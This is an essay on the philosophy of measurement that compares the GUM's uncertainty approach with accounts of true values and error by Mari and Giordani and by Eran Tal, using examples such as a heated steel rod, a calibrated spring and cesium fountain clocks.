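The GUM gives two reasons for avoiding the term "true value", and they conflict. The first is that "true" is redundant, so the true value of a rod's length is the same thing as its value. The second is that the true value is unknowable. If both are right, the value is unknowable too, yet clause 3.1.1 states that the objective of a measurement is to determine the value of the measurand. Dropping the adjective therefore does not remove the original difficulty. The GUM more or less admits this in Annex D, which states that nobody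 can ever know the value of a measurand exactly.

Mari and Giordani conclude that there is no good reason to consider the two approaches incompatible. They trace the supposed incompatibility to an older disagreement between realists, who hold that measurement discovers an existing value, and instrumentalists, who hold that it assigns one. The GUM can be used without choosing between these views, because its rule for combining uncertainties is the same as the classical rule for combining errors. Mari and Giordani propose relating true values to models of the measured quantity.

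In *Truth and uncertainty*, the atmospheric scientists von Clarmann, Compernolle and Hase (2022) raised broader objections while trying to standardize how researchers report errors in satellite data. They argue that error and uncertainty are the same concept from two perspectives. A measured value has an error, and that error makes people uncertain about the true value. Scientists since Gauss have used "error" for both the unknown signed difference and a statistical estimate of its size, but the GUM reserves the word for the first. In their view, the GUM's narrower definition changes the terminology without adding insight.

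von Clarmann and colleagues also argue that the true value returns "through the back door". The GUM's definition of uncertainty refers to the measurand, which is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and the JCGM treats the value of that quantity as its true value. A defender could reply that the definition mentions only the values that people attribute to the measurand, which need not include a true one. But they have to be values that people could *reasonably* attribute. It is reasonable to attribute a length of 1000.161 mm to the rod, and unreasonable to attribute 1003 mm, because the evidence indicates that the rod's length is close to the first figure and far from the second. It is hard to explain the difference without mentioning the length that the rod has.

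The same scientists reject the argument from unknowability. *Error or Uncertainty?*, a summary on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, points out that a definition can refer to a value nobody knows. "The age of the oldest tree in the forest" is a clear description even if no one has counted the rings. To estimate the likely size of an error, an experimenter needs to know the main ways the measured value can depart from the true one and how large each effect might be. Nobody in the classical tradition claimed to know errors exactly. The scientists add that testing a theory involves judging how well an observation represents the real state of the world, and that a concept of uncertainty unconnected to that state could not help with this.

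The philosophers de Courtenay and Grégis start from the practice of correction. A raw reading depends on the particular instrument, place and day. Before another laboratory can use the result, someone has to remove the effects of those circumstances, which makes sense only if there is a value the result should have. They therefore treat the true value as a regulative idea, a target that guides the work even though nobody can confirm reaching it. Accuracy then depends on how reliable the correction process is and whether other people can criticize it.

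A correction for a scale that reads 5 g too high would support their argument better than the rod's temperature correction. The rod has different lengths at 26 °C and 20 °C, so a defender of the GUM can say that the technician is converting one into the other, with no error involved. Correcting the scale, however, presupposes that the display should have shown something else. The GUM itself relies on this idea. Clause 3.2.3 contains the assumption that, after correction, the expected *error* from a systematic effect is zero.

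Raghu Kacker of NIST has defended the GUM's original position most consistently. In *True value and uncertainty in measurement* (2018), he argues that most measurands are incompletely described and so, like the sheet, have a range of true values. Uncertainty in the GUM's sense concerns only the values that people assign on the basis of measurement, so it applies whether the measurand has one true value or many. This is an advantage over a 95% interval for "the" true value, which Kacker thinks does not apply to a measurand with a range of them.

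Kacker is right that true values play no part in the arithmetic, since nobody enters one into the measurement function. Clause E.5 of the GUM shows that interpreting the law of propagation in terms of errors around true values gives the same result, with the same uncertainty, as the GUM's own interpretation, provided that both treat probability as degree of belief. Without that, someone who thinks in terms of errors cannot assign a variance to a systematic error. The new interpretation of probability was therefore the change that affected laboratories' numbers.

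Other metrologists have not kept to the operational view. Kacker (2020), in *Operational Measurement Uncertainty and Bayesian Probability Distribution*, complains that later JCGM documents restored the older practice of stating a possible error relative to the true value. *Coverage Intervals* (2021) calls the middle of the GUM's interval "an estimate of the true value of the measurand". In 2023 the JCGM adopted a definition of uncertainty that refers to doubt about a true value.

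The operational view is weakest when a mistake goes unnoticed. Suppose the technician's thermometer is stuck at 26 °C while the rod is at 30 °C. The correction should have been 0.115 mm instead of 0.069 mm, so the reported length is 0.046 mm too great, about three and a half times the stated uncertainty. The GUM had to use the concept of error to warn about such cases. Under clause 3.3.2, an unrecognized systematic effect cannot be taken into account when evaluating the uncertainty of a measurement result "but contributes to its error".

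A defender of the operational view can point out that further measurements reveal such mistakes. The GUM tells experimenters to revise their model when independent determinations of the same measurand show that it is incomplete. If a second laboratory reports 1000.115 mm, the technician will look for a fault, trace it to the thermometer, and assign the rod a different length, without comparing anything with a true value. But the first result would have been 0.046 mm too large even if nobody had measured the rod again.

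## True values inside a model of the instrument: Mari and Giordani

The stuck thermometer is awkward for a theory of measurement that has uncertainty but no error. The metrologist Luca Mari and the philosopher Alessandro Giordani think metrologists need both concepts. In *Modeling measurement*, they argue that a value can be true of a quantity as modeled, while uncertainty also covers how well the model fits the actual object.

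### A sheet of paper as a rectangle

Mari and Giordani use the example of the area of a sheet of paper. Most people would measure two sides and multiply them, which treats the sheet as a rectangle and its area as independent of humidity or anything else. If the sides are 210.0 mm and 297.0 mm, the product is 62,370 mm². That is the true area of a rectangle with those sides, and they call such a value a model true value.

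No real sheet is a perfect rectangle. Suppose the blade that cut this one was slightly askew, so the bottom edge is 210.0 mm long and the top edge 210.4 mm. The sheet's area is then about 62,429 mm², or 59 mm² more than the product. Someone who measured only the bottom edge multiplied correctly but can't know about the extra 59 mm². If they know that blades are imperfect, though, they can allow for such differences by stating an uncertainty.

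There is uncertainty within the model too, because a ruler measures length with limited precision. The area would be slightly uncertain even if the sheet were a perfect rectangle. At this stage of the argument, truth concerns only the relation between the number and the rectangle, while uncertainty also concerns the relation between the rectangle and the sheet.

Mari and Giordani take this scheme from philosophers of science who regard models as mediators between theories and the world. On this view, a model is more or less successful depending on how closely it resembles its object, but only a statement can be true or false. Mari and Giordani hope this will satisfy both sides of the old dispute, because realists get a true value and instrumentalists can still insist that people construct the framework in which it appears.

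### Three steps in a spring

The paper example leaves out the instrument. To include one, Mari and Giordani analyze a spring that someone uses to measure force.

When the user hangs a load on the spring, the force stretches it. This empirical step involves only physical quantities, a force and a length, with no numbers yet. The function τ_q maps each force to the length it produces. The user has to assume that the same force always produces the same length, either because a theory of springs implies it or because the spring has behaved that way so far.

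In the evidential step, the user reads the length against a ruler and gets a value, such as 150 mm. The function *d*_out maps each length to its value.

The inferential step goes from the value of the length to a value of the force. It relies on a function τ_v, which gives the length value to expect for each force value. The user knows the length and wants the force, so the function has to be inverted. The whole measurement *m* is the composition of the three steps, read from right to left:

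*m* = τ_v⁻¹ ∘ *d*_out ∘ τ_q.

Suppose the spring is 100 mm long with nothing on it and gets 20 mm longer for each newton of force, which is roughly the weight of 100 g. If *v* is the force in newtons and *v*′ the length in millimetres, then τ_v and its inverse are

*v*′ = 100 + 20*v* and *v* = (*v*′ − 100)/20.

A reading of 150 mm gives a force of 2.5 N.

The inverse exists only where each length corresponds to a single force. If a metal stop prevents the spring from stretching beyond 220 mm, loads of 6 N and 9 N both give 220 mm, so the length doesn't determine which load was on the hook.

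The evidential step prevents a regress. The spring's length is a quantity, and if finding its value took another full measurement, the user would need a second instrument, then a third to measure the second's output. Mari (2012), in *On the relations between error and uncertainty in measurement*, points out that adding instruments only converts one quantity into another, without ever producing a value. At some point a person or a device has to recognize a pattern and record it without further inference. For example, a user sees that a pointer lines up with a mark, a circuit assigns a voltage to one of its digital levels, or an examiner counts the right answers on a test.

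Mari calls the resulting values "true-by-design", because the instrument's designer decides which value goes with which indication. Designers face a trade-off between how certain and how specific a reading is. With marks 10 mm apart, almost nobody would misread the spring, but a reading would give the force only to the nearest 0.5 N. Marks 0.5 mm apart would give it to the nearest 0.025 N, but users would sometimes pick the wrong mark.

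### The same process with a different unknown

The figures of 100 mm and 20 mm per newton come from calibration. The user hangs reference weights of 1, 2 and 4 N on the spring, reads lengths of 120, 140 and 180 mm, and fits the line *v*′ = α + β*v*, which gives α = 100 and β = 20.

This differs from a measurement only in what the user already knows. In both cases, a load stretches the spring and someone reads its length.

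| Procedure | Value of the force | Value of the length | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Known from the reference weight | Read off | Sought |
| Measurement | Sought | Read off | Known from the calibration |
| Later check of the calibration | Known from the reference weight | Read off | Known from the calibration, now under test |

Mari and Giordani contrast this with an engineering textbook in which the true value is the *input* of a measuring system and the measured value is its output. They consider the textbook's description a plain mistake. A spring responds to a force, not to the number 2.5, which appears only when the user applies the calibration. They agree with critics of true values that objects do not contain numbers for instruments to pick up, but they think the critics are wrong to conclude that truth and error have no place in measurement.

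The textbook picture also implies that a perfect instrument would copy its input. Mari, Carbone and colleagues object in *A structural interpretation of measurement and some related epistemological issues* that this ignores the work of defining the measurand. But they also reject the operationalist alternative, on which a result describes whatever quantity the instrument interacted with. People report results for others to use elsewhere, so the results have to describe the intended quantity.

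### Error against a known reference

Mari and Giordani find a use for the word "error" in the kind of procedure shown in the last row of the table. They call this procedure metrological characterization, and it can test two properties of an instrument.

To test precision, the user hangs the same load on the spring several times and calculates the standard deviation of the lengths. The force must stay the same, but the user doesn't need to know its value, and the spring doesn't need to be calibrated. To test trueness, which is the closeness of the average result to a reference value, the user needs a calibrated spring and a load of known force.

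Suppose that a year after the calibration, five trials with a 3 N reference weight give lengths of 161, 162, 163, 162 and 162 mm. The standard deviation is 0.7 mm, or about 0.035 N. The mean of 162 mm corresponds to 3.10 N, so the spring now has a systematic error of +0.10 N at this load. The user can calculate this error because the value of the force was available before the test.

This also explains why manufacturers can print accuracy figures for their instruments, even though the VIM3 defines accuracy as closeness to a true value and adds that it has no numerical value. Mari and Giordani treat accuracy as a property of instruments, which manufacturers can test against known references, and uncertainty as a property of results.

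The error of +0.10 N was found in a test with a known force. To apply it to an unknown load, the user must assume that the spring has not changed since the test and must have some idea of what went wrong. If the spring has become 2 mm longer at every load, every reading is 0.10 N too high. If it has become softer and now stretches by 20.67 mm per newton, the error is 0.10 N at 3 N but only 0.03 N at 1 N. A test with a second reference weight would distinguish these cases, but the user would still need a model of the spring to estimate the error at loads between the weights.

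Other doubts remain even after the user corrects the error. The reference weights are themselves uncertain, the straight line may only approximate the spring's behaviour, and correcting for temperature takes another instrument, which is also subject to disturbances. Users can't check all of this each time they use the spring, so they rely on judgment and express the remaining doubt as uncertainty. Mari and Giordani conclude that errors are one of several groups of causes of uncertainty, and that a proper evaluation needs the concepts of both error and uncertainty.

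### Whether accepted values are true values

The lengths on the ruler and the forces of the reference weights were available without further inference. Mari and Giordani call these operative true values. An operative true value belongs to an actual quantity, such as the length of a particular spring, and people accept it for the purpose at hand but can revise it later. A model true value is true of an idealized object, as 62,370 mm² is of the area of an idealized rectangle. True values are therefore more accessible on this account than for de Courtenay and Grégis (2017), who hold that measurement aims at the true value but nobody can confirm reaching it.

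It also partly answers the skeptic who argues that nobody can establish the error of any measurement without already knowing the true value. People can establish an instrument's error by using it on something whose value they already accept. But the force of a new, unknown load is not an operative true value. Mari and Giordani themselves say that the truth of an indication is not enough for measurement, because it concerns the length of the spring and the user wants to know the force.

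The skeptic can also question the reference values. Suppose the maker stamped "3 N" on a weight that really pulls with 3.1 N. The spring is then working correctly, and the error of +0.10 N comes from the weight. Once the user finds out, they will revise the operative true value from 3 N to 3.1 N, although the weight pulled with 3.1 N all along. Only the value the user accepted has changed, so "accepted value" would be a more accurate name than "true value". A stipulation can make a reference value strictly true only where it defines the unit, as it did for the old kilogram.

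This shows that laboratories can find and correct faults with much less than the skeptic demands, though I don't think it refutes the skeptic.

### Whether a result is true only of the model

Model true values have a different weakness. The figure of 62,370 mm² is true of a rectangle with sides of 210.0 and 297.0 mm by multiplication alone, whatever the shape of the sheet. Whether the result is any good depends entirely on how well the rectangle fits the sheet, and it is hard to say how large the misfit is without referring to the sheet's own area.

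In *Modeling measurement*, Mari and Giordani write that a statement can be a true description of a successful model, but is not true with respect to the world. Taken literally, this would mean that a cook's report that some flour has a mass of 500 g is true or false only about a model of the flour. Mari and Giordani consider this view a partial solution, which is one reason they introduce operative true values for actual quantities.

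Mari and Giordani (2018) defend a stronger position in a later talk, *(Some notes about) Truth in measurement*. They start from the point that an equation such as "the length of this pen = 0.123 m" can be true or false, but a value such as 0.123 m cannot be either by itself. "True value" is shorthand for the value in a true equation. The problem is then to say under what conditions such an equation is true.

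Mari and Giordani work through the conditions for a mercury thermometer. The temperature of a body determines the length of the mercury column. The user matches the end of the column to the nearest mark and reads the label beside it. So far, the label is useful only to someone with the same thermometer. Calibration links the label to a public scale, which other people have built from objects with stable temperatures, and the user can then report 20 °C. Each step is a function, and the final statement is true if the statements about the steps are true.

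Some of these conditions are easy to meet, because the maker put the marks on the thermometer and chose their labels. Others require that neither the thermometer nor the temperature standards change between calibration and use. The step from temperature to column length depends on a model. The user assumes that a longer column means a hotter body, and infers the order of temperatures from the order of lengths. If anything else affects the column, the user has to know how.

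Mari and Giordani conclude that statements of measurement results can be true and that, although these statements depend on a model, they "are about the world, not about a model". This is more convincing than the earlier formulation. The user needs the model to infer the temperature from the column, but the resulting claim is about the body.

Binary stars, an example from Mari and colleagues, show why the difference matters. Astronomers can work out the total mass *M* of two stars that orbit each other from the size of the orbit, *r*, and the time that one orbit takes, *T*:

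*M* = 4π²*r*³/(*GT*²),

where *G* is the gravitational constant. The simplest model assumes that the orbit directly faces the observer. If it is in fact tilted, so that *r* appears 10% smaller than it is, the calculated mass comes out 27% too low. The low figure follows correctly from the face-on model, just as 62,370 mm² follows from the rectangle, but it is false of the stars. Astronomers can find this out without knowing the mass in advance. In an orbit seen face-on, the centre of mass lies at a focus of the ellipse, whereas in a tilted orbit it appears displaced from the foci of the ellipse that they observe.

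Theory still affects what a measurement statement means. *On Theory Dependence of Truth in Measurement* (Giordani and Mari, 2021) asks whether this makes the statement's truth depend on theory too, since people use theories both to define measurands and to describe how instruments work. To address the question, the paper distinguishes the sense of a quantity term from its reference, a distinction that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense because they present it in different ways.

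The distinction suggests that a theory of mass helps to fix what the cook means by "the mass of the flour". Once the phrase refers to a particular quantity, whether 500 g is correct depends on the flour. Two physicists with different theories could then disagree about the same mass, rather than each being right relative to their own theory.

However, the phrase must refer to something, and it is doubtful that Teller's example, "the velocity of sound in air", does. Mari and Giordani can treat mild cases of this problem as definitional uncertainty, but that does not help if the theory behind the term is so mistaken that no quantity comes close to fitting it.

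Truth in this account is therefore conditional as well as relative to a model. If the thermometer and the standards are stable and the model of the mercury column is right, the body really is at 20 °C. The technician with the stuck thermometer believed that all these conditions held, and could not tell from the reading of 26 °C that one of them had failed. The skeptic is right that the technician could not be certain of having found the rod's true temperature, but wrong to infer from this that the rod had none. The technician could have looked for another observation that the model failed to fit, as the astronomers did with the tilted orbit.

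## Error as disagreement among models: Tal's account

The technician with the stuck thermometer could have discovered the fault by finding an observation that did not fit the measurement model. Eran Tal bases a general account of measurement on this kind of search. His doctoral dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), draws on case studies he carried out with NIST. In it, he argues that anyone who measures a physical quantity represents a physical process with an idealized model and estimates one of the model's parameters.

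### Estimating a parameter

For the steel rod, the process involves the rod, the instrument and the warm room. The model is the equation that links the reading to the rod's length at 20 °C, which is one of the model's parameters. The equation assumes that the whole rod is at one temperature and expands by the same amount for every degree, though neither is exactly true.

The model can reverse the order of two readings. Suppose one rod reads 1000.230 mm at 26 °C and a second reads 1000.200 mm at 20 °C. The first has the higher reading, but its length at 20 °C is 1000.161 mm, so it is the shorter rod. Cases like this support Tal's claim that nobody can obtain measurement outcomes just by mapping the structure of the indications.

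People can also test measurement outcomes. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, summarizes Tal's view that outcomes explain past indications and predict future ones. For example, if the rod is 1000.161 mm long at 20 °C, the instrument should read about 1000.276 mm at 30 °C. If a technician warms the rod to 30 °C and gets a different reading, some part of the model is wrong.

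*A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) argues that idealizations in measurement models are necessary for establishing accuracy and objectivity, even though these intentional distortions appear to threaten both. No two laboratories have the same temperature, air pressure or instruments, so their raw readings are not comparable. They become comparable once each laboratory works out what its instrument would have shown in the same idealized conditions.

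The main requirement on the models is coherence, which Tal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into two parts. First, a model's assumptions must fit the background theory of the quantity, which helps ensure that the instrument measures the intended quantity. Second, outcomes must be consistent across different instruments, environments and models. If they are, people can attribute the result to the object rather than to a peculiarity of one instrument or environment.

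The first requirement need not be circular, even though scientists also use measurements to test theories. The encyclopedia discusses an example from the physicist Allan Franklin and colleagues, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they get hotter. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, but the experimenter can check it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which responds to pressure, so the test does not have to assume its own conclusion.

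### Five senses of accuracy

People who disagree about whether a measurement is accurate may mean different things by "accurate". Tal's 2011 article *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* distinguishes five senses. The table applies them to a cook's report that some flour has a mass of 500 g.

| Sense | What accuracy consists in | What it means for the cook's report |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | Closeness of the measured value to the true value | The flour's actual mass is close to 500 g |
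| Epistemic | Closeness to one another of the values that people could reasonably attribute to the quantity | The evidence rules out everything except a narrow range around 500 g |
| Operational | Closeness of the measured value to one obtained from a measurement standard | A comparison with brass weights also gives about 500 g |
| Comparative | Closeness of the values that different instruments or conditions give | The neighbours' scales also give about 500 g |
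| Pragmatic | Sufficiency for a purpose | The report is good enough for baking a cake |

A report can be accurate in one sense but not another. If the brass weights are all 1% too heavy, the report may be accurate in the operational sense but not in the metaphysical one. Nobody can check metaphysical accuracy directly. The epistemic sense corresponds to the GUM's concept of uncertainty, and the encyclopedia calls it metaphysically neutral because it does not presuppose that true values exist. In the epistemic sense, imprecision is one kind of inaccuracy, because scatter in the readings widens the range of reasonable values.

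### A clock that no laboratory can build

Tal's main case is the second, which is defined as the time that a certain kind of microwave radiation from cesium-133 atoms takes to complete 9,192,631,770 cycles. This definition might seem to guarantee that a cesium clock is accurate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Measure the Second With Record-Breaking Precision*, for example, states that nothing can be more accurate than the cesium clocks on which the definition is based.

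No real atom matches the one in the definition, however. According to Inside Science, the definition refers to a cesium atom at absolute zero, whereas countless interactions with the environment can affect a real clock. In the best cesium clocks, called fountains, lasers slow a cloud of atoms almost to a standstill and toss it upwards through a chamber filled with microwaves. The atoms pass through the chamber again as they fall. Physicists adjust the frequency of the microwaves until as many atoms as possible change from one energy level to the other. That frequency is close to the one in the definition, but warmth, magnetic fields and other disturbances shift it slightly.

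NIST ran such a clock, NIST-F1, in Boulder, Colorado, about 1,650 m above sea level. The table gives approximate sizes for three of the effects on a fountain clock at that height, calculated from standard physics. The calculations assume walls at about 27 °C and a magnetic field of 0.1 microtesla, a typical strength for such clocks. All frequencies are in parts in 10¹⁵.

| Departure from the reference conditions | Shift in frequency | Effect of a small mistake in the model |
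|---|---|---|
| Height above sea level | +180 | 0.11 for one metre of height |
| Magnetic field | +46 | 0.09 for 0.1% of the field |
| Heat radiation from the walls | −17 | 0.23 for one degree of temperature |

The shift due to height differs in kind from the other two. Time passes slightly faster at altitude, so a clock working correctly in Boulder ticks faster than one at sea level. The correction converts its rate to the sea-level rate that the international time scale uses, much as the technician converts a length at 26 °C into one at 20 °C. The other corrections remove the effects of disturbances that are absent from the definition. Physicists apply the magnetic field on purpose, because it separates energy levels that would otherwise overlap, and then subtract the shift it causes.

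The remaining uncertainty is much smaller than the corrections. According to a NIST announcement in PAC World's *Time Related Issues*, the successor clock, NIST-F2, would neither gain nor lose a second in about 300 million years, which made it about three times as accurate as NIST-F1. These figures imply uncertainties of about 0.1 parts in 10¹⁵ for NIST-F2 and 0.3 for NIST-F1. Scientific American's *Ultraprecise Clocks Approach Chronometry’s Final Frontier* gives a larger uncertainty for NIST-F2, 0.3 parts in 10¹⁵. Both sources give an uncertainty above zero, but it would be zero if cesium clocks were accurate by definition. For NIST-F1, an uncertainty of one degree in the wall temperature would account for most of the total.

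Tal concludes that the definition of a unit does not completely determine what the unit's name refers to. Idealized models have to connect the definition to its realizations, the devices that approximately satisfy it. Smithsonian's statement is partly right. A ytterbium clock may come closer to the undisturbed frequency of ytterbium than any cesium clock comes to that of cesium. But converting ytterbium's frequency into seconds as currently defined requires comparing it with cesium's, and the cesium clocks limit that comparison. That limit doesn't mean the cesium clocks are free of error.

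### Making the model less idealized

The simplest model of a fountain clock treats the atoms as undisturbed and uses the microwave frequency without correction. Physicists make the model less idealized by adding one disturbance at a time. According to theory, radiation from the walls shifts the frequency by an amount that grows with the fourth power of the absolute temperature. Including this shift adds theory to the model and requires measuring the walls' temperature. The encyclopedia cites Tal for the general point that de-idealizing models in this way makes physical measurements more accurate.

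Physicists can also change the apparatus to fit the simpler model. NIST-F2 surrounds its atoms with walls at about −193 °C. This reduces the radiation shift from 17 parts in 10¹⁵ to less than 0.1, and a one-degree mistake in the temperature hardly matters.

How much detail a model needs depends on its use. According to Scientific American, a good commercial cesium clock is accurate to about 500 parts in 10¹⁵. All three effects in the table are smaller than that, so the clock's owner can often ignore them.

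### Comparing clocks

A laboratory could make all these corrections and still be wrong if it overlooked an effect or calculated one badly. Ask Mathematician's *Q* (2013) points out that someone with a single clock cannot tell whether it is accurate. Tal answers that metrologists compare realizations with one another in light of their respective models.

Tal's test of robustness has two conditions. After the corrections, the differences between the clocks must lie within the uncertainties that physicists have assigned to them, and those uncertainties must come from appropriate models of each clock. Without the second condition, a laboratory could pass the test by claiming a very large uncertainty.

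NIST's two fountain clocks show how this can work. One had warm walls and the other cold, so radiation alone would make their raw frequencies differ by about 17 parts in 10¹⁵. After correction they should agree to within about 0.6 parts in 10¹⁵, twice the combined uncertainty of 0.3 and 0.1. If the theory of the radiation shift were wrong by 5%, the clocks would differ by about 0.85 and fail the test. Comparing two warm clocks would not have revealed this error, because it would have affected both equally. Agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy when the effects being corrected differ between the instruments, but it still cannot rule out a bias they all share.

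In 1982 three physicists at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) calculated the radiation shift from the physics of the atom, not from a disagreement between clocks. The clocks of the time ran near room temperature and agreed about as well as anyone expected, but the calculation showed that they departed from the definition. This is an example of the first part of coherence, because the clocks' models did not fit background theory.

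Official timekeeping depends on comparisons of this kind. *Timing is Everything* describes how International Atomic Time combines signals from many atomic clocks, each corrected for its speed and its position in the Earth's gravity. NIST and other laboratories keep scientists on call in case a clock starts to behave strangely. Since nobody has the correct time in advance, the scientists check whether the clock departs from what the models and the other clocks lead them to expect.

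Tal objects to treating the average as an estimate of the real time, and each clock's distance from it as an estimate of that clock's error. In a passage of *Making Time* (2016) quoted by the course blog *Caesium Seconds* (2020), he writes that Coordinated Universal Time, the civil time scale based on the average, "is not an estimator of a mind-independent parameter". Metrologists choose how to weight the clocks and when to steer the result, and they occasionally add a leap second. These are partly decisions about what the standard should be. But not every result is conventional, since a committee cannot decide whether a warm clock and a cold one agree after correction.

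Metrologists' rules also support Tal's description. In 2024 a BIPM task force released criteria for redefining the second, which might happen as early as 2030. According to Scientific American's *Is It Time to Redefine Time?*, at least three clocks at different institutions must measure the new standard, and laboratories must routinely compare the results with those from other types of clock.

### Calibration without a better instrument

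The cook calibrated a kitchen scale with borrowed brass weights, and Mari and Giordani's user calibrated a spring by applying known forces to it. The physicists at NIST had no better clock to calibrate theirs against. Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, concludes that standards are useful for calibration but not necessary. He describes calibration as building models of a measurement process and testing predictions derived from them.

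The cook treats the scale as a black box, recording what goes in and what comes out. Someone could instead model each part of the scale, with one equation for how the sensor bends under a load, another for how temperature affects it, and another for the circuit that produces the display. According to Venner's *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (2022), Tal calls this a white-box model. Physicists calibrate a fountain clock this way when they work out the effect of each disturbance separately.

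Even in black-box calibration, the values of the standards can be revised. The spring that reads 3.10 N under a weight stamped "3 N" may be correct if the weight is too heavy. But suppose it also reads 1.10 N under a 1 N weight from another maker. The user could still attribute both discrepancies to the weights, but only by supposing that two makers happened to make the same mistake. A single change to the model of the spring accounts for both readings.

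Tal accordingly defines measurement outcomes as the ranges of parameter values that best serve several aims, including making the models predict accurately and cohere with one another. The user considers the spring and the weights together and looks for the values that best fit all the readings. Mari and Giordani treated the stamped values as true for the calibration, but on Tal's account they are further evidence to fit, though usually very good evidence.

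### What "error" means on this account

Tal's account suggests a way to calculate an error without knowing a true value. Take one indication *r* and interpret it with two models. Model *M*₀ is the one that someone originally used, and *M*₁ is the best one available after tests against theory and other instruments. If *y* is the value that each model yields, then

error = *y*(*r*, *M*₀) − *y*(*r*, *M*₁).

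For the kitchen scale, *M*₀ assumes the display is correct and gives 505 g. *M*₁ subtracts the offset found with the brass weights and gives 500 g, so the error is +5 g. For a fountain clock with warm walls, a model that omits radiation gives a frequency 17 parts in 10¹⁵ lower than a model that includes it. These errors have a sign and a size, as in the classical theory, but they are always relative to a better model, so the calculated error changes if someone improves on *M*₁.

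This formula is a reconstruction, not Tal's own definition. He comes closest in the abstract of his dissertation, where he writes that claims about accuracy, error and which quantity an instrument measures "can only be adjudicated relative to a choice of idealized modelling assumptions". Venner's notes on a later chapter by Tal contain a similar statement, that calibration evaluates accuracy by examining coherence among models, not correlations among instrument indications. Both statements are about how people *settle* questions of error and accuracy.

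The slogan "error is incoherence among models" is a reader's gloss, and it goes further than Tal does by treating a disagreement as an error. If two clocks differ by 5 parts in 10¹⁵, the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which clock is at fault. One clock might be off by all 5 parts, or both might be off by less in opposite directions. An error belongs to a particular outcome, and its size can be determined only after someone has repaired the models.

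The slogan also turns a claim about evidence into a claim about what errors are. Radiation from the walls of the 1970s cesium clocks affected them before anyone had calculated the shift. A defender of the slogan could reply that the clocks' models already conflicted with physics, though nobody had noticed. That works for the clocks, because the shift followed from accepted theory. It works less well for the stuck thermometer, because no theory implied that it was stuck, and if nobody had measured the rod again, no other outcome would have conflicted with the first. The defender would have to appeal to measurements that somebody *could* have made, and the obvious explanation for why those would have disagreed with the first is that the rod had a different length from the one reported.

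Tal's own claim does not have this problem. One can accept that people settle questions of error only by comparing models and still believe that the rod has a length. His account leaves open whether true values exist, so it helps anyone who wants to understand laboratory practice without first deciding that question. But it does not replace true values with coherence, as some might have hoped.

### Two lengths for one rod

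Suppose a second laboratory cools the technician's steel rod to 20 °C and measures it with an interferometer, an instrument that determines length by counting wavelengths of light. The laboratory's result is 1000.100 mm, with a standard uncertainty of 0.010 mm. The technician's result was 1000.161 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.013 mm.

Metrologists judge such disagreements by metrological compatibility, which the JCGM defines in entry 2.47 of the VIM3. Two results *y*₁ and *y*₂ are compatible if

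|*y*₁ − *y*₂| ≤ *k* · *u*(*y*₁ − *y*₂),

where *k* is a chosen multiple, often 2, and *u*(*y*₁ − *y*₂) is the standard uncertainty of the difference. If the two measurements are independent, this uncertainty is √(0.013² + 0.010²), or about 0.016 mm. The gap of 0.061 mm is about 3.7 times as large, so the results are incompatible. A note to the entry adds that, when this happens, either a measurement was incorrect, perhaps because someone assessed its uncertainty as too small, or the quantity changed between measurements.

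The laboratories could look for a mistake in one of the models. The technician's result would be 0.061 mm too high if the rod had been at 31.3 °C instead of 26 °C. That 5.3 °C difference is more than ten times the thermometer's stated uncertainty, so the thermometer would have to be faulty. Alternatively, the rod might be brass with a steel-coloured coating. Brass expands by about 19 millionths of its length per degree, so the technician's reading would give 1000.116 mm, which is compatible with the interferometer's result.

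The mistake could equally be in the second laboratory's model. Light has a slightly shorter wavelength in air than in a vacuum, and the difference depends on air pressure. If the second laboratory is as high as Boulder but its operator entered sea-level pressure, the calculated length is about 0.049 mm too short. The corrected result is 1000.149 mm, which is compatible with the technician's.

These repairs all restore compatibility but imply different lengths for the rod. The two results alone cannot show which repair is right, but each repair has other consequences that can be tested. A faulty thermometer should give a wrong reading in ice water, a brass rod should not attract a magnet, and a barometer would show whether the operator had entered the right pressure. A repair that passes such a test has support beyond the agreement it was meant to produce.

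The laboratories might instead decide that they had been overconfident. Raising the technician's uncertainty from 0.013 to 0.029 mm, or multiplying both uncertainties by about 1.9, would make the gap equal to twice its uncertainty. A larger uncertainty would be reasonable if the technician found that one end of the rod had been several degrees warmer than the other. Without such a reason, it would hide the conflict and fail Tal's condition that uncertainties come from appropriate models.

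Both laboratories may also have measured correctly. Suppose the technician's instrument has flat jaws that touch the rim of each end, while the interferometer reflects light from the centre. If one end is hollow by 0.061 mm, the rod is 1000.161 mm long at the rim and 1000.100 mm long at the centre. The laboratories would have measured different quantities because "the length of the rod" was too vague to distinguish them.

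### Choosing between an error and a second quantity

Tal examines this choice in *Individuating Quantities* (2019), which Jalloh quotes at length. Tal sets three conditions for calibrating one instrument against another. The user must model both instruments as measuring the same quantity, correct their results for the systematic errors the models identify, and find that the corrected results agree within the limits the models set.

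No one can establish any of these conditions independently of the others. Testing whether the two laboratories agree requires first correcting their results. But working out the corrections requires assuming that the laboratories measured the same length, because otherwise a difference between the results would not indicate an error. Agreement between the corrected results therefore cannot be independent evidence for that assumption. Testing the assumption separately would require another calibration, with its own assumption, and so on.

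The evidence therefore never settles whether a discrepancy is an error or a difference between two quantities. A laboratory could treat the hollow end as a source of error and add 0.061 mm to every interferometer result. Conversely, a strict operationalist could say that the technician with the faulty thermometer correctly measured a different quantity, the rod's "length by this thermometer".

Tal's solution is to judge the alternatives by how well the whole system of models and theories fits together. He describes the assumption of a common quantity as part of a regulative ideal, which aims to "keep quantity concepts unified and background theories simple". On this view, people normally start by looking for an error and introduce a second quantity only if it makes their theories work better. "Length by this thermometer" has no other use, such as helping to predict whether the rod will fit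 into a gap or how much the rod weighs. The lengths at the rim and at the centre are both useful, because the first determines whether the rod fits between two flat plates and the second determines where light reflects from it.

Scientists have drawn both conclusions about the Earth's rotation. According to atomic clocks, days vary in length and typically differ from 86,400 seconds by a millisecond or so. It is much simpler to treat the Earth as an inaccurate clock than to insist that it rotates perfectly evenly and that atomic clocks all speed up and slow down together. The second view would require the physics of atoms to include variations that match the rotation of one planet. Astronomers still measure the Earth's rotation as a quantity in its own right, because they need to know which way the planet is facing. Leap seconds keep civil time in step with it.

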